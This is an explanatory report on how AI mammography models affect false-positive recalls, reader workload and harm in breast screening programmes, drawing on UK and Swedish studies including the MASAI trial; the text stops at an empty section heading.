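# Counting the workload and harm of false positives before AI enters screening programmes

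## How a screening programme works and where algorithms enter it

Screening means testing people who feel well to find a disease before it causes symptoms. A screening programme systematically offers a test of this kind to a defined population and follows up everyone whose result is positive. Only a small proportion of the people tested have the disease, and the test always gives a positive result for some who do not.

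In breast screening, trained specialists do this picking by eye, from X-rays called mammograms. Companies and university groups have built AI models that learn from large collections of past mammograms and score each new case for suspicion of cancer. Some of these models find cancers that human readers miss, but some also mark more healthy women as suspicious than the readers do. Before adopting a model, a programme needs to know how many extra false alarms to expect, how much work they will add for the service, and how much harm they will do to the women.

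### From invitation to result

Women in England receive their first breast screening invitation between their 50th and 53rd birthdays, then another every three years until they turn 71, according to the NHS leaflet *Your guide to NHS breast screening*. At a clinic or mobile unit, a mammographer takes two X-rays of each breast, one from above and one from the side. The visit takes no more than half an hour.

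Two people then read her images. Double reading is compulsory in England under the official *Breast screening pathway requirements*. In some services the second reader can see the first reader's opinion. If the two disagree, the case goes to arbitration, a further human review that settles whether to call her back. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covers five UK services. Three of them arbitrated only disagreements, while the other two arbitrated every case that either reader suspected. The share of cases going to arbitration ranged from 2.7% to 12.1%, so the same false alarm can create much more work in one service than in another.

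About 96 women in 100 get a letter, normally within two weeks, telling them they need no further tests. The service recalls the other four for more tests and should offer each an appointment within three weeks of the mammogram. The recall usually comes by letter, and under the *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*, services should avoid letters that arrive on a Friday or at the weekend, when a worried woman would have nobody to ring.

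At the assessment clinic she meets a specialist nurse. Staff examine her, take further X-rays and usually do an ultrasound scan. If something still looks suspicious, they take a small tissue sample with a needle (a biopsy), and specialists from several disciplines meet to agree on the result. The official *Breast screening care pathway* lists three outcomes: she has cancer and goes on to treatment, she does not have cancer and waits for her next routine invitation, or, exceptionally, the tests are inconclusive and she comes back early for another assessment.

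Most recalled women do not have cancer. According to NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025), services in England referred 68,664 women for further checks in 2023–24 and found 16,677 cancers, about one for every four referrals. The remaining 52,000 or so women had a false-positive recall, one that ends with no disease found. Recall is most common at a woman's first screen, when readers have no earlier images for comparison. In Northern Ireland, services referred 5.1% of women after a first screen and 2.1% after a later one, according to HSCNI's *Breast Screening Programme Annual Report 2023-2024* (2026). The national standards set the acceptable limits at 9% and 4%, so programmes already limit recalls, whether or not they use AI.

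In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, with no arbitration to catch that reader's false alarms. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske, Lee et al., 2023) analysed 2.3 million American examinations from 2011 to 2018. Radiologists recalled 10.3% of women after ordinary digital mammography and 8.3% after tomosynthesis, a newer technique that builds a layered image of the breast. About one in 19 women recalled after digital mammography had cancer, compared with one in 14 after tomosynthesis. European programmes generally aim to recall 3–7% of women, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

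Single reading probably explains only part of this gap. Most of the American examinations took place one to three years after the previous one, and more than a fifth were of women in their forties. The women examined were therefore less likely to have cancer, which by itself makes a larger share of recalls false.

### The arithmetic of a rare disease

The following terms are enough to work out how a test will perform in a given population. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of the tested population who have the disease. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease. A recalled woman is most likely to ask about this figure, because it estimates her chance of having the disease.

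The fifth term, operating point, applies to models in particular. A model gives each case a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off, or operating point, above which it flags a case. Lowering the cut-off finds more disease but also produces more false positives, even with the same software and images.

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 80 of them have cancer. The test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96%. It flags 72 of the 80 women with cancer and misses eight. It also flags 4% of the 9,920 women without cancer, which is about 397. Of the 469 women flagged, 72 have cancer, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 15%.

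The same test could also be used in a clinic for women who already have a lump or another symptom. If, for illustration, 1,000 in every 10,000 of these women have cancer, the test flags 900 of the 1,000 and 4% of the other 9,000, which is 360. The PPV is now about 71%, although the test has not changed.

| Setting (10,000 women, sensitivity 90%) | Cancers | Specificity | True positives | False positives | PPV |
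|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 80 | 96% | 72 | 397 | 15% |
| Screening, one point less specific | 80 | 95% | 72 | 496 | 13% |
| Clinic for women with symptoms | 1,000 | 96% | 900 | 360 | 71% |

The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

When prevalence is low, the last term, (1 − prevalence), is close to one, so the false-positive rate applies to nearly everyone screened. This is why the middle row of the table matters so much. Lowering specificity by one percentage point adds 99 false positives, an increase of a quarter, while raising sensitivity by one point finds 0.8 more cancers. A model that raised sensitivity from 90% to 95% and lowered specificity from 96% to 95% would find four more cancers in these 10,000 women and flag 99 more women who have none, or about 25 for each extra cancer found.

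The numbers in the invented example are close to real ones. Screening in England found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women in 2024–25, among 2.15 million who attended, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). In a programme of that size, a one-point drop in specificity would wrongly flag about 21,000 more women a year. The Google model that Kelly and colleagues tested flagged 6.5% of cases when it read alone, and about 14% of those women had cancer. The first human reader flagged 5.5%, and a similar share of them had cancer. After the second reader and arbitration, the services recalled only 4.0%, so the example describes a single read better than a whole programme. Arbitration would stop many of the 21,000 from being recalled, but someone would still have to review their images.

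Sensitivity depends on which cancers the researchers count. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months. They included interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due, and cancers found only at the next screen. On that basis, the model's sensitivity was 54%, against 44% for the first reader. When they counted only cancers that the original screen had detected, the model's sensitivity was 91%. Onega and colleagues followed women for 12 months and found a sensitivity of 87% for tomosynthesis. The 90% in the example is therefore a short-follow-up figure and isn't comparable with the 54%.

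A trial can also find a model's specificity "noninferior" even when the model produces many more false positives. Kelly and colleagues reached this finding with a specificity of 94.3% for the model and 95.2% for the first reader. They had set a margin of five percentage points in advance, which they describe as stringent by the standards of earlier research. In the worked example, a five-point loss would add 496 false positives, raising the total from 397 to 893. The actual loss was 0.9 of a point, or about 90 women in 10,000. Kelly and colleagues warn that specificity can hide such differences and that false-positive rates show them more clearly.

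A model can also be more specific than a human reader in some groups of women. Among women attending for the first time, the same model flagged 7.1% and the first reader flagged 11.8%. The model also found slightly more cancers, so it raised fewer false alarms.

### Four roles for a model

The workload and harm a false positive causes depend heavily on who handles it first, and that depends on where in the screening pathway the programme places the model.

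In the arrangement most studied in Britain, the model replaces the second reader. One human and the model each judge the case, and disagreements go to arbitration as before. A false positive from the model goes first to the arbitration panel, and the woman may never hear of it. When Kelly and colleagues simulated this with past cases, arbitration reads rose from 7,740 to 12,408, although total reading time fell. In the companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from two NHS centres. They overruled wrong recalls by the model, which restored some of the lost specificity, but they also overruled some correct recalls of women whose cancers came to light only later. Both studies used stored mammograms for these comparisons, and Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*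 notes that more work is needed to prove the approach in live practice.

A programme can instead let the model sort cases, sending those with low scores to one reader and those with high scores to two. The Swedish MASAI trial did this, randomly assigning 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. In this design, a false positive from the model adds to the readers' workload because a healthy woman's images get two readers when one would have been enough. The model also marked suspicious areas for the readers, so a wrong mark could have swayed them towards recall, but this does not seem to have happened often. The trial's results paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), reports higher sensitivity than double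 reading at the same specificity. This is the best evidence so far that a programme can detect more cancers without more false recalls.

In the GEMINI study in north-east Scotland, two humans read the mammograms of 10,889 women as usual, and the model then looked for suspicious cases among those they had not recalled, as Pulse+IT describes. *AI integration in breast cancer screening increases detection rate, reduces work burden*, in The ASCO Post, reports that further human review of these cases led to the detection of 11 additional cancers, about one for every thousand women. Each false positive from the model gives the reviewers a case to re-examine after two colleagues have already decided against recall. A model used this way can only add recalls, so any false positive that the reviewers fail to dismiss adds to the programme's existing total.

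The last role for an algorithm is to select people for another test. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, reported a randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, in which a model chose women for a magnetic resonance scan. According to AuntMinnie, the model worked from mammograms that had come back negative. A false positive here sends a woman for a scan when she would otherwise have received an all-clear, and it adds to the MRI unit's workload. Salim and colleagues note that qualified MRI staff are lacking and that the equipment is expensive.

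In American practice, one radiologist reads each examination, so a model may advise that radiologist instead of replacing a second reader. The radiologist alone then decides whether a false mark leads to a recall letter. Ambinder and colleagues compared 21,630 examinations from before the introduction of an AI tool with 24,520 from after it and found no significant change in either recall or detection, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*.

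### The claim and its premises

The claim examined here is that when a model finds disease earlier but produces more false positives, somebody should count the added workload and harm before a screening programme adopts it. The claim rests on six premises.

1. Low prevalence multiplies false positives. This is arithmetic, and the example above is the whole of the proof. It does not show that any given model will lower specificity. In 2021 the record was poor: Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021), in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, found that 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. The results from MASAI and from Kelly and colleagues are much better.

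2. False positives use up capacity that is limited. Each one takes a reader's time, and those that survive arbitration take a clinic appointment and sometimes a biopsy. How much this matters depends on whether the model frees more time elsewhere than it consumes.

3. False positives harm the people who receive them. The harm ranges from a few anxious weeks to an invasive procedure that the woman did not need, and its size is a matter for evidence.

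4. Detection alone does not prove benefit. Finding a cancer sooner helps only if earlier treatment changes what happens to the person, and some cancers would never have harmed her at all (finding one of these is overdiagnosis).

5. An operating point embodies a value judgement. Kelly and colleagues had to pick one for a trial run in London, in which the model read live cases without affecting anyone's care. They aimed for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and for less than two and a half times the usual arbitration. These are sensible limits. But no amount of data about mammograms could have produced them, because they express how much extra work and worry the team thought an extra cancer was worth.

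6. The count is best made before adoption. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening, takes broadly this view. Introducing a test "is not simply a technical 'swap'", it wrote in UK National Screening Committee's *What the UK NSC looks for when considering new screening tests* (2026), since a new test can alter how many people test positive, how many referrals follow and how many staff the service needs. It expects evidence on harms and resources across the whole pathway before it will consider a proposal. This is the premise most open to dispute. Gathering that evidence takes time, and if the model is a good one, women will go on having cancers missed while the counting is done.

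## What counts as a false positive

Anyone counting a model's false positives has to choose which event to count. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on the GEMINI study, where the model rechecked mammograms that human readers had passed. Its 1,345 flags led reviewers to recall 55 women and find 11 extra cancers. Counting flags gives 1,334 false positives, a measure of the reviewers' extra work. Counting recalls gives 44, the number of women without cancer who got a letter calling them back.

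### From a mark on an image to an operation

False positives can be counted by marked area instead of by flagged case. Google's model draws a box around each area it scores as suspicious, and one woman's images can have several boxes. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the model drew 0.12 false boxes per case among women without cancer. An earlier British study of older detection software found 1.59 false boxes per case.

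A false positive can also end at any step after a recall, such as a further scan, a biopsy or, for a few women, surgery. Hofvind, Ponti and colleagues (2012), in *False-positive results in mammographic screening for breast cancer in Europe*, collected figures from 20 European programmes. At first screens, the programmes recalled 9.3% of women for further assessment and took needle biopsies from 2.2%. Only 0.19% had surgery and turned out not to have cancer. A programme that reported only operations would appear to do almost no harm, while one that reported only recalls would count a ten-minute scan the same as an operation.

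A model can raise more flags without causing more recalls, because people review the flags before anyone sends a recall letter. In the second-reader study of 45,602 women, at least one reader flagged 8.7% of the women without cancer (about 3,900) with two human readers and 11.8% (about 5,300) with the model. Pairs of human readers then arbitrated, and would have recalled 3.5% of the women without cancer with two human readers and 3.2% with the model. They dismissed 2,307 of the 3,124 false flags from the model that reached them, about three-quarters.

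That result depends on arbitrators having the time and confidence to overrule the model. If they were short of time or had learned to defer to it, more of the same flags would become recalls. A programme therefore can't use the model's standalone specificity to work out how many extra women it will recall.

### Ten years of mammograms

Most women attend screening many times, so the risk from a single round understates their overall risk of a false positive. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analysed nearly three million screening examinations of 903,495 American women aged 40 to 79. They called a recall false-positive if no breast cancer, invasive or in situ, was diagnosed within a year and before the next screen. After ten years of annual screening, 56.3% of women could expect at least one false-positive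 recall with digital mammography, compared with 49.6% with tomosynthesis. Screening every two years lowered these figures to 38.1% and 35.7%, so screening less often reduced the risk more than switching to tomosynthesis did.

Individual risk varies widely around these averages. For women in their forties having annual tomosynthesis, the ten-year risk ranged from 31% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts to 67% for those with extremely dense ones. All the estimates exclude a woman's first mammogram, and including it would have raised them.

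European figures are much lower. Jacobsen, Abraham and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Cumulative False-Positive Risk of Screening Mammography*, applied the same definitions to American data and to two Danish programmes, in Copenhagen and on Funen, and included first screens. After five two-yearly screens, 31.7% of the American women had had a false-positive recall, compared with 12.3% in Copenhagen and 5.1% on Funen.

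Many European studies report the risk of a false positive over ten two-yearly screens, or about twenty years, and readers can easily mistake this for a ten-year figure. Over that period, Hofvind and colleagues' pooled estimate was 19.7%, and BreastScreen Norway's was 18.0%, according to Medicine Matters.

| Programme | Screens | Period | At least one false-positive recall | At least one leading to a biopsy or other invasive procedure |
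|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, annual (Ho and colleagues) | 10 | 10 years | 50–56% | 11–12%* |
| United States, two-yearly (Ho and colleagues) | 5 | 10 years | 36–38% | 7%* |
| Copenhagen, two-yearly (Jacobsen and colleagues) | 5 | about 10 years | 12% | not reported |
| Funen, two-yearly (Jacobsen and colleagues) | 5 | about 10 years | 5% | not reported |
| Norway, two-yearly (Medicine Matters) | 10 | about 20 years | 18% | 5% |
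| Europe, pooled, two-yearly (Hofvind and colleagues) | 10 | about 20 years | 20% | 3% |

*The American figures count recommendations for a biopsy.

Jacobsen and colleagues found that the gap between the countries wasn't explained by the screening interval, the switch from film to digital images or the choice of statistical method. The remaining possible explanations are differences between the women, which they could only partly rule out, and differences in how services read images and decide whom to recall. The second matters for AI because a programme makes the same sort of decision when it chooses a model's operating point. Even within Denmark, one programme's cumulative risk was more than twice the other's.

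### Why repeated rounds are hard to add up

The simplest way to get from one round to many is a formula. If each round carries the same false-positive risk *p*, and the rounds are independent of one another, the chance of at least one false positive in *T* rounds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

A woman in England who accepts every invitation to breast screening attends about seven times. Suppose, for illustration, that each visit carries a 3% risk of a false-positive recall. Her risk of at least one false-positive recall over seven visits is then 19%. If an AI model raised the risk per visit by one percentage point, to 4%, her risk over seven visits would rise by almost six points, to 25%.

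White and Algeri (2023), in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, used this formula for five cancers and six sexually transmitted infections. They estimated that 85.5% of American women who followed all the national recommendations would have at least one false positive in their lives, and 38.9% of men. (Those are their baseline groups, which exclude smokers, pregnant women and men who choose prostate screening.)

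The formula's two assumptions can make its answer badly wrong. Jacobsen and colleagues published round-by-round counts for the American women, which we can use to check this. Across all rounds, 12.0% of examinations ended in a false positive. The table shows the results of different calculations for eight screens.

| Calculation | Risk after eight screens |
|---|---|
| The average rate, 12.0%, in every round | 64% |
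| Each round's own rate, with rounds independent | 47.5% |
| Each round's rate among women with no earlier false positive | 43.6% |
| Observed among the 950 women who completed eight screens | 41.9% |

The biggest error comes from applying the average false-positive rate to every screening round. More than half of the examinations were first screens, where the rate was 16.9%, but it fell to 7.2% by the second screen. The average therefore overstates the rate in later rounds.

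The estimate falls from 47.5% to 43.6% when false positives at different screens are no longer assumed to be independent. At the second screen, about 10.4% of women who had already had a false positive got another, compared with 6.5% of the rest. Some women have breasts that are persistently hard to read, so false positives cluster in the same women. Assuming independence therefore overstates how many women will ever have a false positive and understates how many will have several. Relaxing the assumption also appreciably changed the absolute estimates for bowel screening in *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening*.

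In Copenhagen the clustering almost disappears. About 2.1% of women with an earlier false positive had another at the second screen, against 1.9% of the others. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that this independence makes sense only if radiologists learn from earlier mammograms and stop recalling women for a finding they have already cleared. Google's model does not analyse earlier images, so it could in principle flag the same harmless speck of calcium every three years, leaving the arbitrators to dismiss it each time. A single-round test cannot measure the size of that effect, which is a good reason to distrust any lifetime figure a supplier derives from one.

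### Results that resemble a false positive

People most often confuse false positives with overdiagnosis, the detection of a real disease that would never have harmed the person. The biopsy correctly confirms the disease, so the flag counts as a true positive under the usual measures and raises the model's sensitivity and PPV. Unlike a woman with a false-positive recall, who eventually learns that she does not have cancer, an overdiagnosed woman is told that she does and usually goes on to treatment she did not need.

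Doctors can't identify a woman whose cancer would never have harmed her, because once they have treated her nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Researchers have to infer the number of such cases from whole populations, and Freeman and colleagues cite estimates ranging from 1% to 54% of screen-detected cancers. They also cite autopsy studies suggesting that about 4% of women die with breast cancer but not because of it. A model that was good at spotting tiny calcium deposits might find more of this harmless disease, which would raise its detection rate without benefiting the women.

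An incidental finding is something real but unrelated to the disease being screened for, such as a widened artery on a lung scan. Incidental findings don't measure how well the test finds cancer, but they can lead to appointments and further tests, so they need to be counted separately.

An indeterminate result leaves open whether a woman has cancer. American radiologists who think a finding is probably harmless often ask the woman to come back after six months. Ho and colleagues counted these requests separately and found that about 17% of women screened annually for ten years could expect at least one false-positive request. Including these requests in the recall figure would hide the months women spend waiting.

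A correct flag can also look false because humans overruled it. In the second-reader study, this happened to 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. Of these cancers, 13 were found at the original screen, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the model had flagged 32.4% of all interval cancers in the study. After arbitration, only 8.8% were still marked for recall, not much above the 5.9% with two human readers.

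The arbitrators had some reason to dismiss the model's flags. Researchers knew the position of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those the model had not marked it correctly. In another 20, it had marked the cancer but had also drawn boxes elsewhere. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, which the readers could use for comparison and the model could not. For all 93 women, the model's flag was a true positive and the service's final decision was a false negative, but at the time their cases would have looked just like the thousands of false flags the arbitrators rightly dismissed.

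### Two awkward cases

Suppose a model flags a cluster of calcium specks in a 66-year-old woman's mammogram, and a biopsy shows low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct). Ho et al. and Jacobsen et al. both count this as cancer, so the flag is a true positive. If the cells would never have spread beyond the duct in her lifetime, she has also been overdiagnosed.

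Now suppose the arbitrators overrule the flag and nobody takes a biopsy. The cells cause no trouble, and her next mammogram looks the same. Her record shows no cancer, so the same flag on the same cells counts as a false positive. Studies of stored mammograms can have this problem because the original readers decided who had further tests. Freeman and colleagues warn that this biases the results, since doctors are more likely to find a cancer in a woman they have recalled. Such studies can miss both some of a model's correct flags and some of its overdiagnoses.

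Kelly and colleagues compared how well their model and the first reader detected lower-risk and higher-risk cancers. They classed low- and intermediate-grade in situ cancers as lower-risk, and high-grade in situ and all invasive cancers as higher-risk. Sensitivity for higher-risk cancers was 55% for the model and 44% for the first reader. For lower-risk cancers it was 53% and 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra detections were not mainly of the mildest disease, which is reassuring, but this doesn't rule out overdiagnosis, since some invasive cancers also grow very slowly.

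The second case is a small nodule on a lung scan. The doctors cannot tell what it is, so they repeat the scan at intervals for two years. It doesn't grow, and they discharge the patient. The result was indeterminate for those two years and became a false positive only at the end. Under a one-year rule like the one Ho and colleagues used, it would have counted as a false positive at month 12, with another year of scans to come. If the nodule had started growing in month 18 and proved to be cancer, the first scan would still have counted as a false positive under that rule, although the doctors were right to keep watching.

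A programme could also count one nodule followed up with four scans as one false positive or as several. Counting it once keeps the error rate accurate, and recording the number of scans and months of waiting alongside it captures the burden.

### Flags that prove right later

Researchers disagree on how long to wait before calling a flag false. The Norwegian analysis used six months and the American one a year. Kelly and colleagues used three months in their live trial and 39 months in their main study of 115,973 women.

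Of the 2,001 cancers included, readers had found 876 at the original screen, 336 were interval cancers, and 789 were found at the next round, about three years later. The model flagged 91.3% of the cancers readers had found at the original screen, 25.0% of the interval cancers and 25.1% of the next-round cancers. That is about 800, 84 and 198 women, or 1,082 in all.

| Cancers counted | Number | Flagged by the model | Sensitivity | Flags that count as false |
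|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen | 876 | about 800 | 91.3% | about 6,740 |
| Found within 39 months | 2,001 | about 1,082 | 54.1% | about 6,460 |

The longer follow-up adds 1,125 cancers that the original screening had not found, and most of them escaped the model as well.

The last column follows from the model's overall flag rate of 6.5%, or roughly 7,540 women. About 282 flags that would have looked false soon after the screen turned out to be right by the end of follow-up. These early warnings are an achievement, but they make up only about 4% of the apparently false flags, and the other 96% still looked false after more than three years.

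The model flagged 25% of the women with a later cancer, about four times the rate expected by chance, given that it flagged just under 6% of the women who stayed free of cancer. But many of the flags on women with a later cancer marked the wrong place. Among the interval cancers it flagged, the model marked the correct breast in 88.0% and the precise lesion in only 58.1%. Among the next-round cancers it flagged, it marked the precise lesion in 53.1%. Overall, the model flagged and correctly located only about one in seven interval cancers.

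If the service had recalled the woman because of such a flag and found the cancer at assessment, she would have been diagnosed months or years sooner. Kelly and colleagues could not test how often this would happen, because the women's screening visits were long past. The clinic would probably have examined healthy tissue if the model had marked the wrong spot, and a correctly marked cancer might still have been too small to confirm. If the woman then went back to routine screening and her cancer appeared 18 months later, the recall would have done her no good, although the flag was correct. It might even have harmed her if the all-clear made her slower to report a lump.

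However, a woman cleared at assessment does not return to average risk. Román, Hofvind and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term risk of screen-detected and interval breast cancer after false-positive results*, followed 1.1 million women in Denmark, Norway and Spain. After a false-positive recall, a woman's risk of a later screen-detected or interval cancer was about double that of women with negative results. After a second, it was more than four times as high, and the risk stayed raised for 12 years. AuntMinnieEurope's *Cancer risk after false-positive mammography differs by patient* describes a separate cohort of nearly half a million women, in which 11.3% of those with a false positive developed breast cancer within 20 years, compared with 7.3% of the others.

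Part of the explanation may be that the assessment missed a cancer that was already there. In an earlier paper, Román (2016), the relative risk was almost four at the next screen but only 1.25 three or more screens later, as would be expected if cancers had been missed. But missed cancers can't explain all of the increased risk. According to ecancer's *15233 women with false positive mammography results found to have increased risk*, between 40% and 45% of the later cancers appeared in the opposite breast from the original finding. For many women, then, the suspicious image seems to have been a sign of general risk.

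These studies followed women whom human readers had recalled, and a model's flags may not carry the same information. Even if they do, the information helps only if the programme acts on it, such as by offering an earlier mammogram or a different kind of scan. Without that, a woman whose assessment finds nothing should be counted as a false-positive recall, whatever happens to her later, because she has still had the letter, the tests and the wait. An earlier diagnosis should count as a benefit of the model only if she receives one.

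## When finding disease earlier is a benefit

Earlier treatment often helps a patient more than later treatment. A surgeon can usually remove a small breast tumour, but doctors can rarely cure one that has spread to the bones. However, doctors can cure some cancers just as well after symptoms appear, and other cancers spread before any test can find them. Earlier diagnosis doesn't help patients with either kind and only makes them cancer patients for longer.

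People whose cancers are found through screening usually live longer after diagnosis than people who went to a doctor with symptoms. That difference doesn't show that screening works, because it could appear even if screening had never saved a life.

### Why survival figures flatter screening

Lead time is the period between the day a test finds a cancer and the day symptoms would have led to the diagnosis. Suppose 100 women have cancers that would be diagnosed from symptoms at 65 and kill them at 69. Their five-year survival would be 0%. If a test finds all 100 cancers at 62 and treatment makes no difference, the women still die at 69, but five-year survival rises to 100% because they live for seven years after diagnosis. Webb, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials*, point out that screening reduces deaths only if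 it improves survival measured from the date when symptoms would have appeared.

Length bias arises because a test has more chances to catch a slow-growing cancer than a fast one. Suppose ten fast cancers and ten slow ones start in a town every year. A test can detect a fast one for one year before it causes symptoms, and a slow one for four years. On any given day, about 10 fast cancers and 40 slow ones are detectable. Suppose the fast kind kills 60% of patients and the slow kind 20%, regardless of when they are diagnosed. Patients who arrive with symptoms are split evenly between the two kinds, so 40% of them die. If the whole town is tested on one day, four in five of the cancers found are slow, and only 28% of those patients die. The test seems to have cut the death rate by 30%, even though it helped no one. Overdiagnosis is the extreme case of this bias.

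A cancer's stage describes how far it has spread, from stage I (small and confined to one organ) to stage IV (spread to distant parts of the body). Screening aims to produce a stage shift, which is a move towards earlier stages at diagnosis, but an apparent shift can be an illusion. The table starts with 100 cancers in an unscreened population and shows what different imaginary tests might do.

| Scenario | Stages I–II | Stage III | Stage IV | Stages III–IV together | Late-stage share |
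|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 50% |
| Test finds 25 extra harmless cancers | 75 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40% |
| Test catches 10 late cancers while still early | 60 | 15 | 25 | 40 | 40% |
| Test catches 10 stage IV cancers at stage III | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50% |

Finding 25 harmless cancers lowers the late-stage share to 40%, just as catching ten dangerous cancers early does. Only the number of late-stage cancers distinguishes the two cases. But that number does not change when a test catches stage IV cancers at stage III, which might still help some patients.

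Two trials of chest X-rays for lung cancer had results close to those in the harmless-cancer row. According to Webb and colleagues, doctors diagnosed more lung cancers in the screened groups, and surgeons could operate on a larger proportion of them. But neither the number of inoperable cancers nor the number of deaths fell.

A randomised trial that counts deaths avoids these biases. Researchers measure everyone's survival from the day of randomisation, so lead time cannot lengthen anybody's measured survival. They also compare whole groups, including people whose cancers the test missed, so it does not matter which cancers the test finds most easily. But Webb and colleagues estimate that such trials take 5 to 15 years, by which time a supplier may have replaced the software several times. Researchers therefore look for a surrogate outcome, an early measure that can stand in for deaths. The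 two largest recent trials of machine-learning tests in screening both relied on one.

### MASAI

The MASAI trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which tend to be fast-growing. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, who led the study, describes their frequency as a central measure of a screening test's effectiveness.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers excluded 19 women from the analysis. In the AI group, software sorted the examinations between single and double reading, and the women noticed no difference. The researchers followed everyone for two years.

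| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

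The counts in the top row follow from the sensitivities and the interval cancers, and they match the 29% rise in detection that Lund University reports. Radiologists' screen-reading workload fell by 44%.

A specificity of 98.5% means that about 800 women in each group of 53,000 had a false-positive recall. Total recalls must have been slightly higher with AI, roughly 1,130 against 1,050, because the readers recalled more women who did have cancer. About 30% of recalled women had cancer in the AI group, compared with 25% in the other. The confidence interval for specificity was 98.4% to 98.6% in both groups, so a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, or about 50 women per group, could have gone undetected. Even that would be less than one extra false positive for each extra cancer, compared with about 25 in the worked example at the start of the report.

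MASAI is the strongest evidence that earlier detection need not increase false positives. Lowering a model's operating point finds more disease early but also produces more false positives, whereas better information can improve detection without that trade-off. In MASAI, radiologists still made every recall decision, but they had a risk score and marks on the images, and they gave a second reading to the cases most likely to benefit from it.

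MASAI did not show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Gommers and colleagues set the margin at 20%. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because the upper limit was just below 1.20, but the interval includes 1, so the trial does not rule out no difference or a small increase.

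Passing the test makes it unlikely that AI raises the interval cancer rate by a fifth or more, but it does not establish that AI lowers the rate. The confidence interval runs from about six fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women to about three more. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The falls in large and aggressive interval cancers are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive results. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial but has not been shown to hold for other women.

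For a service short of radiologists, doing no worse with 44% less reading is already a good result. The 20% margin is still a value judgement, like the choice of an operating point, because the researchers would have accepted some increase in interval cancers in return for the other advantages.

Readers in the AI group found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in that group over the next two years. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so about 65 of the extra detections still need explaining. Chance may explain a few. Some would probably have been found at the next screening round, in which case AI brought the diagnosis forward by a couple of years. Others may be overdiagnosed. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many cancers each explanation accounts for.

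The same uncertainty affects sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%. Most of the improvement could therefore have occurred without any benefit to the women. The interval cancer rate is a better guide, because finding a cancer that would never cause symptoms cannot lower it.

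The type of cancer found is somewhat reassuring. Lund University describes the additional cancers as mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Overdiagnosis is a particular worry with in situ cancers, and Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones. By subtraction, only 7 interval cancers in the AI group and 4 in the other group were in situ, which is too few to conclude much from.

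MASAI did not count deaths, but this matters less for mammography than it would for a new kind of test. Earlier trials have shown that mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer, and Webb and colleagues distinguish between a new screening test and an updated version of a proven one. Bowel screening programmes, for example, replaced an older stool test with a more accurate one without a new trial of deaths, partly because trials had shown that the older test saved lives. A similar argument applies to a model that helps radiologists read the same mammograms, provided that the extra cancers it finds resemble the ones mammography already finds.

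Other programmes can't assume they would get the same specificity. The Swedish radiologists recalled about 2% of women, half the English rate and about a fifth of the American rate for digital mammography. They were already good at dismissing harmless findings, and presumably dismissed many of the software's false marks too. A service with less experienced readers, or one that gives more weight to the software's output, might see more recalls.

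### NHS-Galleri

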